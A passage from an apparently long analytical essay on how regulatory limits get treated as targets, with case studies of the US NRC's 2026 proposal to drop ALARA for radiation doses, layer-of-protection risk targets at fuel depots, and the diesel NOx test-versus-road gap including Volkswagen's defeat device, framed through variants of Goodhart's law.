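The American limit for workers, 50 mSv a year, is loose. If the risk of death is 4 per cent per 1,000 mSv, as ONR assumes, that dose carries a yearly risk of 2 in 1,000, twice the maximum HSE regards as tolerable. In 1991 the NRC declined to adopt ICRP's limit of 20 mSv, citing its own regulatory experience, and its commissioners later rejected a 2012 staff recommendation to prepare the case for a lower limit.

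Few American workers come near the 50 mSv limit. The draft tables for NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* list 133,240 monitored workers, of whom 59,338 had a measurable dose. Those 59,338 received about 68,000 person-mSv in total, an average of roughly 1.1 mSv each. Even if the whole total had gone to workers exactly at the limit, there would have been fewer than 1,400 of them, about 1 per cent of those monitored. The true number must be far smaller, because so many others shared the total. The average understates individual doses somewhat, since the NRC did not adjust these tables for contractors who move between sites and are counted more than once.

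The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs weapons and research sites under its own rules, has similar results. According to the *2024 Summary* that the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education compiled for the department, no DOE worker exceeded the 50 mSv limit in 2024. Only 19 per cent had a measurable dose, and their average dose was 1 per cent of the limit.

These records, like the earlier fall in British nuclear workers' doses, count strongly against the idea that people always use up a permitted risk, but they are weaker evidence of why doses stay low. The NRC attributes the low doses to employers' efforts to manage dose, which it says are generally based on ALARA. But more than half of its monitored workers, and four fifths of DOE's, had no measurable dose, and many of them probably work where there is little radiation to avoid. The amount of work also affects dose. Total dose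 among NRC licensees fell by about 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, although slightly more workers had a measurable dose and the duty was the same in both years. The most likely explanation is a change in the number or type of maintenance jobs.

Firms' spending is the best evidence that the duty has an effect. The NRC puts a dollar value on each unit of dose avoided, and reports that the industry's own values vary widely and are generally much higher. This spending goes to reductions that the limit does not require, though firms may also be motivated by fear of lawsuits or a wish to keep skilled workers available for later jobs. The effect of better technology is hard to separate from that of the duty, since a firm may have bought a robot or extra shielding to comply. Finding out how much the duty contributes would require a country to keep its limits and drop the duty, which the United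 States may be about to do.

### Planning the dose for a job

Suppose a reactor needs a new valve, and fitting it takes 200 hours of work in a room where a person receives 0.5 mSv an hour. The collective dose is 100 person-mSv. Two workers would receive 50 mSv each and use up the whole American limit. Ten workers would receive 10 mSv each, which is lawful in either country, but the collective dose would be at least as large, and probably larger, because each extra worker has to enter the room, find the valve and leave. The individual limit gives the employer a reason to spread the dose among more workers, but only optimisation gives it a reason to reduce the total.

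Suppose that temporary shielding would halve the dose rate, but the people installing it would receive 5 person-mSv. The net saving is 45 person-mSv. The NRC values an avoided dose at $5,200 per person-rem, an older unit equal to 10 person-mSv, so the saving is worth $23,400. If the shielding costs less than that, the planner buys it and expects a total dose of 55 person-mSv. Supervisors can then compare dosimeter readings with the plan during the job. If the crew has received 40 person-mSv with half the work left, something has gone wrong, and the supervisors can stop the job to find out what.

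The figure of 55 person-mSv is a forecast, but people easily come to treat it as an allowance. A manager who is blamed for exceeding it but gets no credit for beating it will want a generous estimate. If the crew is then about to finish at 40, the supervisor may feel free to use the remaining 15 by skipping the last precautions or sending in trainees to watch. The remedy is to lower the forecast when the job goes well and to ask why the next job should need one as high.

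DOE sites have instead set several tiers of administrative control levels below the legal limit. Managers can exceed a tier if they justify it to someone more senior, and as ORISE explains, higher exposures need approval from higher authorities. The system has the same weakness as the British BSO, because a job planned just below the first tier gets no extra scrutiny. DOE tried to guard against this in its regulation by defining ALARA as "not a dose limit but a process" for getting doses as far below the limits as is reasonably achievable.

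### The American review

Opponents of ALARA had tried to remove it before. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The petitioners wanted to abolish ALARA, double the workers' limit to 100 mSv and raise the public's limit to match. They claimed that low doses are good for people. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported regulating on that basis.

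In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle (ALARA). According to the American Institute of Physics, the order described both as lacking a sound scientific basis and criticized the requirement that plants protect people against radiation below natural levels. The order directed the NRC to consult the Department of Energy (DOE) and others, but DOE acted before the NRC did.

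How far DOE went is less clear. In November 2025, a press release from the campaign group NukeWatch, *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (2025), quoted an internal memo whose goal was to "remove the ALARA principle from all DOE directives and regulations". Camacho (2026), in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled the memo on 9 January, and that officials called the change urgent for companies in DOE's nuclear pilot programmes. A week later a spokesperson denied that DOE had removed or modified its ALARA standards "as of now", according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Wright had approved a change that his staff had not yet made. In February the Department of Energy (2026) posted a report assessing how well its sites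 had followed ALARA, but the data were for 2024. By July, McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, wrote that DOE had stopped using ALARA, and the law firm Pillsbury says the department adopted no direct replacement.

The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026 and took public comments until 31 August, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), and in July it expected to finish the rule within months. The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which an employer must do more as expected doses rise. Workers would need training above 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. Existing rules already require both. Later guidance would describe further measures, such as shielding and extra planning.

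The guidance would also let an employer refuse a measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. This is the optimisation formula with α fixed and no disproportion factor. It is stricter than it looks, because at the 5 per cent risk of death per 1,000 mSv that the NRC uses elsewhere in the proposal, it implies spending about $10 million to prevent one death. HSE's 2001 value of £1 million, multiplied by the highest suggested factor of ten, gives a sum of the same order. If every firm applied the American test, doses would rise only to the point where the next reduction costs more than $5,200 per person-rem, which for most jobs is probably well below the limit.

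But the NRC offers the test as one acceptable method, and defines the graded approach by the narrower aim of giving reasonable assurance that doses stay within the limit. For the public, it writes that reducing dose below the limit "in and of itself is not necessary" for health and safety, and serves to maintain a margin. Under ALARA, a lower dose was worth having for its own sake if the cost was reasonable, whereas the new definition justifies it as a way to make a breach less likely.

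### Spending last year's unused dose

One part of the proposal treats slack as an allowance quite literally. Under a "planned occupational dose limit extension", a worker could exceed the yearly limit by drawing on dose that he or she did not receive in earlier years:

dose available = 5 × 50 mSv − dose received this year and in the previous four

The total for any one year could not exceed 100 mSv, twice the normal limit. Under this formula, a worker who has received 1.1 mSv a year has more than 240 mSv available, and so could receive 100 mSv this year and another 100 mSv next year. The ICRP recommends no more than 100 mSv over five years. The employer would have to approve the extension in writing beforehand and tell the worker the expected dose and its risks. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part.

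The NRC reasons that a yearly limit is only a convenient way to divide up a lifetime total. A worker who has stayed far below it has run less risk than was assumed in setting the limit, so there is often "unused retrospective dose that could be safely used". The NRC is right that timing doesn't matter in this sense, because under a linear model it makes no difference to the cancer risk. But the NRC is comparing the worker's risk with the risk that the rules permitted. An extra 100 mSv adds about 4 in 1,000 to the risk the worker was actually running, however careful they were in earlier years.

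The extension could still be the better choice for some jobs. One experienced welder might finish in half the time a rotating team of five would need, and the collective dose would then be lower even though one person receives all of it. It is uncertain whether employers want the option. Since 1991 they have been able to exceed the limit through a "planned special exposure", and the NRC has received no report of anyone using it. The NRC attributes this to the paperwork, but it could equally be that few jobs need it.

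The NRC would also raise the constraint on releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, over twelve times the British BSO for public dose. An operator above 0.25 mSv would have to report its releases and consider improvements, but if these cost too much, it could propose its own higher constraint, below the public limit. Applicants could ask for exceptions to the public limit, with no fixed ceiling. In accident analysis, the NRC now expects doses from the more likely accidents to stay within 25 or 63 mSv, which it describes as "a small fraction of" and "well within" its criterion of 250 mSv. It would replace both figures with 100 mSv.

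### Can the limit stand alone?

The executive order asked the NRC to consider going further by adopting pass-or-fail limits. The NRC decided that the science does not support this. Such a limit makes sense for skin burns, which do not occur below a certain dose. For cancer, the NRC found no agreed threshold, and it cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that if one exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, which is a fifth of the workers' limit.

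The dispute over low doses continues because counting cancers can't settle it. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, the risk of solid cancer rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv, and below that the effect is too small to distinguish from the background rate. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the linear model predicts about 5 extra deaths, but about 2,000 of them would die of solid cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily change that number by 40. Critics of the model say that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to small doses. Its defenders reply that these repairs sometimes fail, and that there is no reason to expect them to work perfectly below a particular dose. The NRC kept the linear model because it concluded that no better one was ready for use.

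If risk falls in proportion to dose, cutting a worker's annual dose from 40 to 30 mSv does as much good as cutting it from 60 to 50, although only the second cut brings the worker within the 50 mSv annual limit. Asked whether doses might creep up, the NRC told McDermott that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that other standards and industry practice would remain. The claim about health effects is easier to accept for the public's limit than for the workers', since a worker who receives 50 mSv a year reaches 100 mSv in two years.

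The better argument for reform is that ALARA doesn't make clear when a firm can stop reducing doses. The NRC says firms are now expected to adopt any available reduction, however small, because a firm that declines one risks enforcement action. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was "just removing the ambiguity", and he expects designers of new, smaller reactors to benefit most. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists answered in Fortune (2026) that critics wrongly think ALARA requires the lowest possible dose at any cost, when it allows trade-offs. The NRC may be right about how ALARA is applied in practice, and Lyman about what the rule requires. If so, they disagree about whether explaining the rule would change the practice. The NRC considered issuing a clarification and concluded that its effect would not last.

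Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, takes a position between the two. In January 2026 she argued that loosening the rules without new evidence would not speed up nuclear construction, as Nuclear News' *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) reports. In July she told Fortune that more clarity would help, but that she had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" and keep ALARA. A binding rule to adopt every measure that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem would have done both. Firms would have known when they could stop reducing doses, but would still have been required to reach that point.

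The NRC expects the whole proposal to save industry only about $9.5 million a year, although it could not quantify every benefit, and faster reactor design might be worth much more. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 18,000 person-mSv a year would cancel that saving. This increase is 27 per cent of the total dose in the 2024 tables. It would raise the average measurable dose only from about 1.1 to 1.5 mSv, so almost every worker could remain far below the limit.

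Existing plants are unlikely to show such a change soon. They already have their shielding and procedures, the NRC would let them continue as they are, and Nieh expects little to change. New reactors are different because their designers decide how thick the shielding will be before anyone has worked in them. Evidence will also be slow to arrive, because Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb (2026) published the final volume of 2024 doses in March 2026, and at that pace figures for 2027 would appear in 2029. The NRC also proposes a threshold below which employers need not report monitoring results. If the smallest doses drop out of the reports, the published average will rise even if nobody's exposure changes, making it harder to tell whether workers are using more of the limit.

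## Chemical plants designed to a numerical risk target

Engineers at a fuel depot have to calculate how often an explosion would happen, because that risk can't be measured like a worker's radiation dose. They commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that the Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed in the 1990s. They compare the calculated frequency with a target that the company has chosen. If the frequency is too high, they specify a safety system reliable enough to bring it down to the target, and the calculation gives them no reason to reduce it further.

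### From a stuck gauge to a safety system

In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) works through the method for a depot that fills a petrol tank from a ship fifty times a year. If the tank overflows in calm weather, petrol vapour can collect in a cloud and ignite.

The analysts first list the initiating events, the mistakes and failures that could start an overflow, and estimate how often each one happens. Staff connect the wrong tank about once in 200 transfers, for instance, or 0.25 times a year. The analysts multiply this by the chance that the vapour ignites (0.8) and the chance of calm weather (0.03). They then multiply by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed. This tank has three layers: a high-level alarm, an independent check by a second operator, and an automatic trip that stops the flow. Each fails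 one time in ten, so the result for the wrong tank is

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6 in 1,000,000 a year

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The alarm uses the tank's ordinary gauge, so it is useless when a fault in that gauge causes the overflow. Chambers gives the alarm no credit in that case.

| Initiating event | Times a year | Layers that count | Explosions per million years |
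|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low during filling | 0.014 | Check, trip | 3.3 |
| Staff connect the wrong tank | 0.25 | Alarm, check, trip | 6.0 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | Alarm, check, trip | 6.0 |
| Ship delivers too much | 0.25 | Alarm, check, trip | 6.0 |
| Inlet valve sticks open during filling | 0.003 | Check, trip | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 22 |

The explosion could kill people outside the depot, so Chambers sets the target at 1 in 10,000,000 a year, about 220 times lower than the total. The depot therefore needs another layer of protection that fails no more than about once in 220 demands. Engineers specify such systems by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 system fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and a SIL 2 system on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so this depot needs SIL 2.

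Analysts who study each cause separately arrive at a weaker requirement for the safety system. For the worst single cause in the table, the system could fail once in 60 demands, which is only SIL 1. If the depot installed a system that just met this requirement, the total would be 3.7 times the target. Chambers, who works for HSE and has reviewed such studies for twenty years, reports seeing many that considered only one cause.

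Once the calculated frequency is at or below the target, he writes, "no further action is required" except to keep the study for later review. A better SIL 2 system that failed only once in 1,000 demands would make the explosion less than a quarter as frequent, but the calculation gives the depot no reason to buy it.

In this example the depot probably loses little by stopping. If the explosion would kill 100 people, the better system would prevent about 0.00016 deaths over twenty years. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £260. Even with a disproportion factor of ten, the operator could refuse to pay more than £2,600 extra.

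Chambers says that good practice is to set the target at a level that is already as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so a company that met it would be right to stop there. Setting such a target in advance is hard because what is reasonably practicable depends on what a further measure costs at a particular tank, and companies often use one set of targets for many different hazards. Few further measures are worth taking once a very low target is met, but many companies choose higher targets.

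### Choosing a target and dividing it

HSE's boundaries between its three regions of risk don't give companies a target. Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, reviewed the LOPA guidance of a range of companies. Some aimed for the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, while others chose a point inside the tolerable region. Aiming for the lower figure saves work later, as with the BSO in the nuclear industry, but at an old plant it may force the operator to install expensive systems for little benefit. The consultants suggest the lower boundary for new plants and the middle of the tolerable region for existing ones.

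HSE's figures cover all the risks a worker faces, while a LOPA study covers one accident, so companies have to divide the limit. They generally divide by ten, assuming that a site has about ten similar potential major accidents. For workers, this turns the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year into 1 in 10,000 a year for each accident. Stanley and colleagues then take the midpoint between that figure and 1 in 1,000,000 on a logarithmic scale, which gives a target of 1 in 100,000.

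Companies that prefer the lower boundary use 1 in 1,000,000 for each accident instead of dividing it among all the accidents. A worker exposed to ten such accidents would therefore face a total risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

Stanley and colleagues also propose targets based on the number of people an accident would kill. At an existing plant, an accident that kills one person should happen at most once in 10,000 years, and one that kills ten people at most once in 100,000 years. For new plants, both frequencies are ten times lower. An accident exactly at the target for existing plants causes an average of 0.0001 deaths a year. Halving its frequency for twenty years would prevent 0.001 deaths, which is worth £1,650 at HSE's 2008 value. With a disproportion factor of three, the operator would have to pay up to £4,950 for a measure that did this.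 The operator could therefore be legally required to install a £4,000 alarm at a plant that already meets its target.

The consultants found that similar plants with similar hazards sometimes use targets that are orders of magnitude apart. Since a target ten times stricter requires protection roughly one SIL higher, two companies may protect the same process very differently for no clear reason. Some of the differences come from mistakes. A common one is comparing the risk to a whole group with a limit meant for one person, which makes the target too strict. Stanley and colleagues had seen studies that wrongly required SIL 3, a system that fails less than once in 1,000 demands, for minor accidents. In other studies, several mistakes happened to cancel out.

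### Ten hazards, each exactly at its share

Suppose a worker faces ten hazards, and the company allots each one a tenth of HSE's limit. The engineers design each to exactly 1 in 10,000 a year. Every hazard meets its target, and the total is 1 in 1,000, the edge of the unacceptable region. If they underestimated one hazard threefold, the true total is

(9 × 1 in 10,000) + (1 × 3 in 10,000) = 1.2 in 1,000

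The worker's risk is now unacceptable, although all ten hazards still comply on paper. An unnoticed eleventh hazard, the same size as the others, would also take the total over the limit, to 1.1 in 1,000.

Overestimates don't make up for this. Overestimating a hazard threefold lowers the worker's total risk by only 0.7 in 10,000, whereas underestimating one threefold raises it by 2 in 10,000. With five hazards underestimated threefold and five overestimated threefold, the total would be about 1.7 in 1,000. A company that uses up every share therefore needs cautious estimates.

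If the company had designed each hazard to 1 in 100,000, the midpoint that Stanley and colleagues suggest, the worker's total risk would be 1 in 10,000. The risk from one hazard would then have to be 91 times its estimate before the total reached the limit.

An analyst can also meet a target for each accident by dividing the accidents more finely. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), an industry group's guidance, compares a worker exposed to ten events, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000, with one exposed to a hundred events, each with a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Both face the same total risk, but only the second worker's hazards all look broadly acceptable. The number of events depends on how the analyst describes them. The association recommends adding up all the risks a worker is exposed to and applying a limit to the total as well as to each event.

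### What reviewers found after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. A group of industry representatives and regulators then proposed that similar depots use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable their overfill protection should be. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asked its laboratory to review the studies that operators sent in. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) compared 15 of the studies and discussed seven in detail, based only on the documents.

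Thirteen of the 15 studies used a target of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, but their inputs differed widely. In one study, the estimated frequency of events that could start an overflow was about twelve a year, and in another it was about one in 4,000 years. The depots received different fuels in different ways, which must explain some of this 50,000-fold range, but it's hard to believe that it explains all of it.

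The reviewers found that the analysts in all 15 studies had taken figures from tables in an industry standard without showing that the figures suited the site. Many had not shown that their protective layers were independent, and two layers often seemed to share a sensor or a controller. Some had counted low staffing twice, once because fewer people would be near the tank and again because fewer would die. One company divided its estimate by five for staff training and by two for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, but the reviewers said that neither reduction belonged in the calculation. Removing both would make the estimated risk ten times higher, enough to raise the required SIL by one level. Only one study included a test of how much the answer depended on an uncertain input.

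Errors of this size matter because a small difference in the calculated frequency can determine whether the operator does anything. In one study the frequency was 0.8 in 1,000,000, just under the target, and the analysts recommended no new system. In another it was 1.6 in 1,000,000, and the analysts recommended SIL 1. The two results differ by a factor of two, much less than the factor of ten that one company had gained from its training and fire alarm.

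Even so, the studies mostly led to more protection. Eleven recommended a new or replacement safety system, which the reviewers thought was a good position given the problems they had found. In eight studies with a target of 1 in 1,000,000, the proposed system would have brought the estimated risk to between 1.4 and 15 times below the target. This is evidence that designers do not always end up exactly at the target. But much of the margin probably came from buying systems in whole SIL steps, and for several depots it was too small to cover a tenfold error.

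### After the target is met

British law requires operators of major hazard sites to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, which HSE treats as the ALARP duty. In its withdrawn guidance for these sites, HSE expected an operator in the tolerable region to list measures beyond good practice that could reduce the risk further. HSE thought an operator could almost always find something more to do short of closing the plant. It commissioned a database of possible measures so that its assessors could check whether the operator had missed any. The operator then had to adopt whichever measures were required under the usual ALARP test.

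HSE also described how some operators grouped possible accidents by severity, started with the most frequent ones in a group, and looked for measures beyond good practice. They then moved on to less severe accidents. An operator could use LOPA in its argument, but HSE warned that a high risk might need a formal comparison of costs and benefits.

HSE put less pressure on operators whose sites were dangerous only because one accident could kill many people, with no individual running a high risk. Its policy was to ask these operators to take cheap measures voluntarily, without enforcing a reduction in risk, and it hoped for larger improvements when the plant wore out. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators*, its current list for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards rules, refers operators to its general advice on ALARP.

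The 61508 Association is more concerned with when the search happens. Its chair, Dil Wetherill, wrote that hazardous industries typically treat ALARP as a "tick-box" exercise at the end of a project. By then the designers have fixed the layout and the process, so adding an instrument is often the easiest change left. The association advises against designing most of a new plant and then using a risk study to decide which safety instruments to add. If a large gap remains at that stage, it wants the designers to reconsider the design. Bunn (2018), in *Guidance on ALARP for Major Hazard Facilities*, likewise asks companies to consider "fundamentally different options", not just to show that the chosen one is tolerable. At a fuel depot, these might include storing less petrol or moving the offices further from the tanks.

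Studying accidents one at a time can also hide a worthwhile improvement. If a cooling-water failure could lead to ten different accidents, a more reliable pump may look like poor value in each of the ten studies but good value when an engineer adds up the benefits. The association also points out that analysts often calculate the risk only to the most exposed person and look no further if it is low, although the benefit of a precaution depends on everyone it protects.

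The association wants operators to keep checking their estimates once the plant is running. In its example, a site has five cooling pumps, each expected to fail once in ten years, and records three failures in two years. The site should have expected one failure in that time, so it had three times as many as expected, not 50 per cent more, as the association says. Chance alone would produce three or more failures about 8 per cent of the time, so the estimate may still be right, but the operator has good reason to investigate. If the estimate was wrong, the error is as large as the one in the ten-hazard example.

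### The case for a stopping point

Engineers can reply that nobody can finish a design without a number. A supplier has to know whether a shut-off system may fail once in 100 demands or once in 1,000, and can't quote a price for "as safe as reasonably practicable". The 61508 Association accepts much of this, agreeing that engineers can't consider the total risk at every step of detailed design and need realistic limits for separate projects and accidents. It also admits that the duty to look for further measures raises awkward questions, such as who has to propose one and what happens if nobody can think of any. Designing to an unnecessarily low figure also means the operator has to maintain extra equipment for as long as the plant runs.

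This is a good argument for using a number to specify a safety system, but the operator can still ask whether some other precaution is worth adding. For existing plants, Stanley and colleagues use the middle of the tolerable region to specify the system, and then expect the operator to consider further ways to reduce risk as part of its ALARP case. These can include better training and tighter control of maintenance work, which are given no credit in a LOPA calculation.

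## Diesel emission limits and the gap between measured and real pollution

A diesel car's pollution is much easier to check than the risk of an explosion at a fuel depot. Regulators measure the car's exhaust in a laboratory before the model goes on sale, and researchers can measure it again on the road. Between 2000 and 2014 the European Union cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars by about 85 per cent. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, estimated in *Emisiones en carretera de automóviles diésel de última generación* (2014) that emissions on the road fell by only about 40 per cent.

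Carmakers passed the laboratory test in different ways. Some tuned their engines to emit just under the limit. Many sold cars whose emissions rose steeply in conditions the test didn't cover. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect the test and lower their emissions during it.

### The limits and the laboratory test

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that form when fuel burns at high temperature, and they harm the lungs. The EU has tightened its NOx limits in stages called Euro standards. ICCT (2014) compared each limit with an estimate of what diesel cars emitted on the road. Both are given here in milligrams per kilometre.

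| Stage | Year | Limit | On the road | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 250 | 800 | 3 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 180 | 800 | 4 |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 80 | 600 | 7 |

In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments collect the exhaust. The pattern in those years was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which never made the engine work hard and included no hills, bad weather or air conditioning. Regulators kept the conditions narrow so that they could compare one car's result with another's.

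The equipment that controls NOx works better in some conditions than in others, as Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014) explain in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars*. Exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) feeds exhaust back into the engine to cool combustion, but the engine tolerates less of it when working hard. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) injects a urea solution that breaks down NOx over a catalyst, but works poorly when the exhaust is cool, as in slow traffic. A lean NOx trap (LNT) stores the gas, and the engine has to burn extra fuel to clear it, which typically adds 2 to 4 per cent to fuel use.

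Lowering emissions therefore required more fuel, more urea or a larger catalyst, which the maker or the driver had to pay for. Like the warehouse robot with its collision limit, a maker got no credit in the test for a car that emitted less than the limit, and could gain in other ways if the car emitted more.

### Measurements on the road

In 2012 ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. It commissioned tests of diesels sold in the United States, where the limit was about 43 mg/km, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University research centre that ran them. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported on three cars driven over five Californian routes with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS), a set of gas analysers connected to the tailpipe.

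On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. In the laboratory, the first car had emitted only 22 mg/km, about half the limit, and the second 16 mg/km, a little over a third. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later reported that both were Volkswagens.

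Franco and colleagues combined these three cars with twelve others, mostly sold in Europe. The 15 cars made 97 trips and covered more than 6,400 km. On average they emitted 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit for NOx, ranging from 1.0 to 25.4 times. Much of the NOx came in spikes lasting a few seconds, often when the driver pulled away from a standstill or went uphill. Six of the cars made only one trip each, so the figures for individual models are rough. But the best car emitted no more than the limit, which suggests the technology to meet it on the road already existed.

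Larger samples confirmed the gap. ICCT compiled government and other tests of 541 Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels, and the Euro 5 cars averaged 4.1 times their limit. Researchers also used remote sensing, which measures emissions by shining light from roadside instruments through the exhaust of passing cars. ICCT's *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018) found almost no fall in diesel NOx between Euro 2 and Euro 5. If worn-out equipment had been the main cause of the gap, the older cars should have been much dirtier than the newer ones. ICCT blamed the makers' calibration, the settings that control the engine and its exhaust treatment.

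The same cars emitted little carbon monoxide or unburnt hydrocarbons on the road, although makers had certified those emissions on the same narrow test. A poor test alone therefore doesn't explain the NOx gap. Diesel engines produce little of either pollutant to begin with, so makers had little to gain from letting them rise. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) blamed the gap on weak test procedures and weak enforcement together.

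### Tuning, untested conditions and cheating

A maker that tunes a car to emit just under the limit is treating the limit as a target. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* (2015) reports average NOx emissions on the official test cycle. Cars that relied on EGR alone emitted 70 mg/km, close to the limit of 80, while those with SCR emitted 50 and those with an LNT emitted 40. Most makers left a fair margin in the laboratory, perhaps because cars of the same model vary and their catalysts age.

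If a car that emitted 70 mg/km of NOx in the laboratory had also emitted 70 on the road, people living beside the road would have breathed no more NOx than the regulator had agreed to. A critic could still have said that the maker should have cut emissions further if the extra cost was small, as British law requires of a chemical plant.

Emissions rose far more in conditions that the official test didn't cover. The article *Dirty diesel cars tested* covers 32 cars, 31 of which met the limit on the official cycle. On a more realistic laboratory cycle, average emissions were 2.3 times higher for cars with EGR alone, 2.8 times higher for those with SCR and 8.0 times higher for those with an LNT. One car emitted 1,167 mg/km, about 15 times the limit. Weather and hills can't explain these increases, because both tests took place indoors.

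Some of the increase is physical, because no engine can recirculate as much exhaust at full load as at low load. The rest comes from choices about catalyst size or the amount of urea. Franco and colleagues argue that tighter limits, combined with test procedures that nobody had updated, encouraged makers to engineer for the test. They also point out that the law technically did not require a car to meet the limit on the road once it had passed in the laboratory. So one can't tell from a high reading on a hill whether the designer had exploited the gap or had never designed for hills.

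Volkswagen's defeat device was deliberate. *10 years after Dieselgate* (ICCT, 2025) reports that nearly 11 million cars worldwide had controls that detected a laboratory test and temporarily changed how the engine ran. On the road these cars emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. Their equipment could evidently hold NOx down for the length of a test, but Volkswagen chose not to use it that way in normal driving. According to CAFEE's timeline, Volkswagen issued a voluntary recall in December 2014, and its engineers admitted to Californian regulators on 3 September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device.

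The legal line between exploiting a gap and cheating is still in dispute. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected carmakers' defence that defeat devices prevented clogging and ageing in the engine. Only an immediate risk of damage that makes the car dangerous to drive could justify such a device, as Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) recount in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*. ICCT then reviewed 1,400 official tests of Euro 5 and early Euro 6 diesels. Depending on the type of test, between 77 and 100 per cent of the results were high enough for ICCT to suspect a prohibited device, although emissions alone can't prove what the software was designed to do.

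In July 2026 the High Court in London took a narrower view of what counts as a defeat device. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that Judge Sara Cockerill examined 20 sample cars from several makers and rejected most of the main allegations. She held that a defeat device must be intended to make the emissions controls work differently when it "senses the test cycle". Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), which predicts appeals, reports that the claimants had argued that emissions should barely differ in and out of the test. On the judge's reading, a maker can let emissions rise on the road without having fitted a defeat device, provided the controls aren't meant to respond to the test itself.

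### How the measure came apart from the pollution

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and a safety margin doesn't protect equally well against all of them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In regressional failures, choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In extremal failures, the measure reaches a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Causal failures occur when the regulator's intervention changes that relation, and adversarial failures when someone with different goals changes it. Measurement error illustrates regressional failure, untested conditions illustrate extremal failure, and the defeat device illustrates adversarial failure.

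A simple model treats a measurement as the true value plus random error. Suppose a carmaker has ten possible calibrations, each of which truly emits 85 mg/km on the official cycle, against a limit of 80, and that readings have a standard deviation of 5. Each calibration has a 16 per cent chance of passing. If the carmaker tests all ten, it has an 82 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes, even though all ten exceed the limit.

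Slack solves this problem well. If the maker accepts only readings of 65 or less, the chance that any of the ten passes falls to about 1 in 3,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that this problem is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because a statistician can correct for the expected error.

The correction depends on large errors being very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selection does little harm when errors follow a normal distribution, as in the example. If enormous errors are common enough, the best scores can come with worse results. The LNT cars show a similar reversal, though not from random error. They had the lowest average on the official cycle in the sample of 73, but in the sample of 32 their emissions rose most on the realistic cycle, where most of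 the other cars did better.

Untested conditions produce an extremal failure. Euro 3 cars emitted about twice their limit on the road. At the same ratio, Euro 6 cars would have emitted 160 mg/km, but they emitted close to 600. To meet such a low limit, makers had added controls that worked well in the part of the engine's range covered by the test, so the old relation between laboratory and road emissions no longer held.

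A laboratory reading below the limit gives some protection. If a car emits 2.3 times as much outside the test, a reading of 35 mg/km keeps its emissions there at about 80 mg/km. If it emits 8 times as much, the reading has to be 10 mg/km. This works only if the multiple stays the same as the reading falls. A maker told to reach 10 mg/km could inject more urea only during the kind of driving that the test covers. The multiple would then rise, and people beside the road would be no better off.

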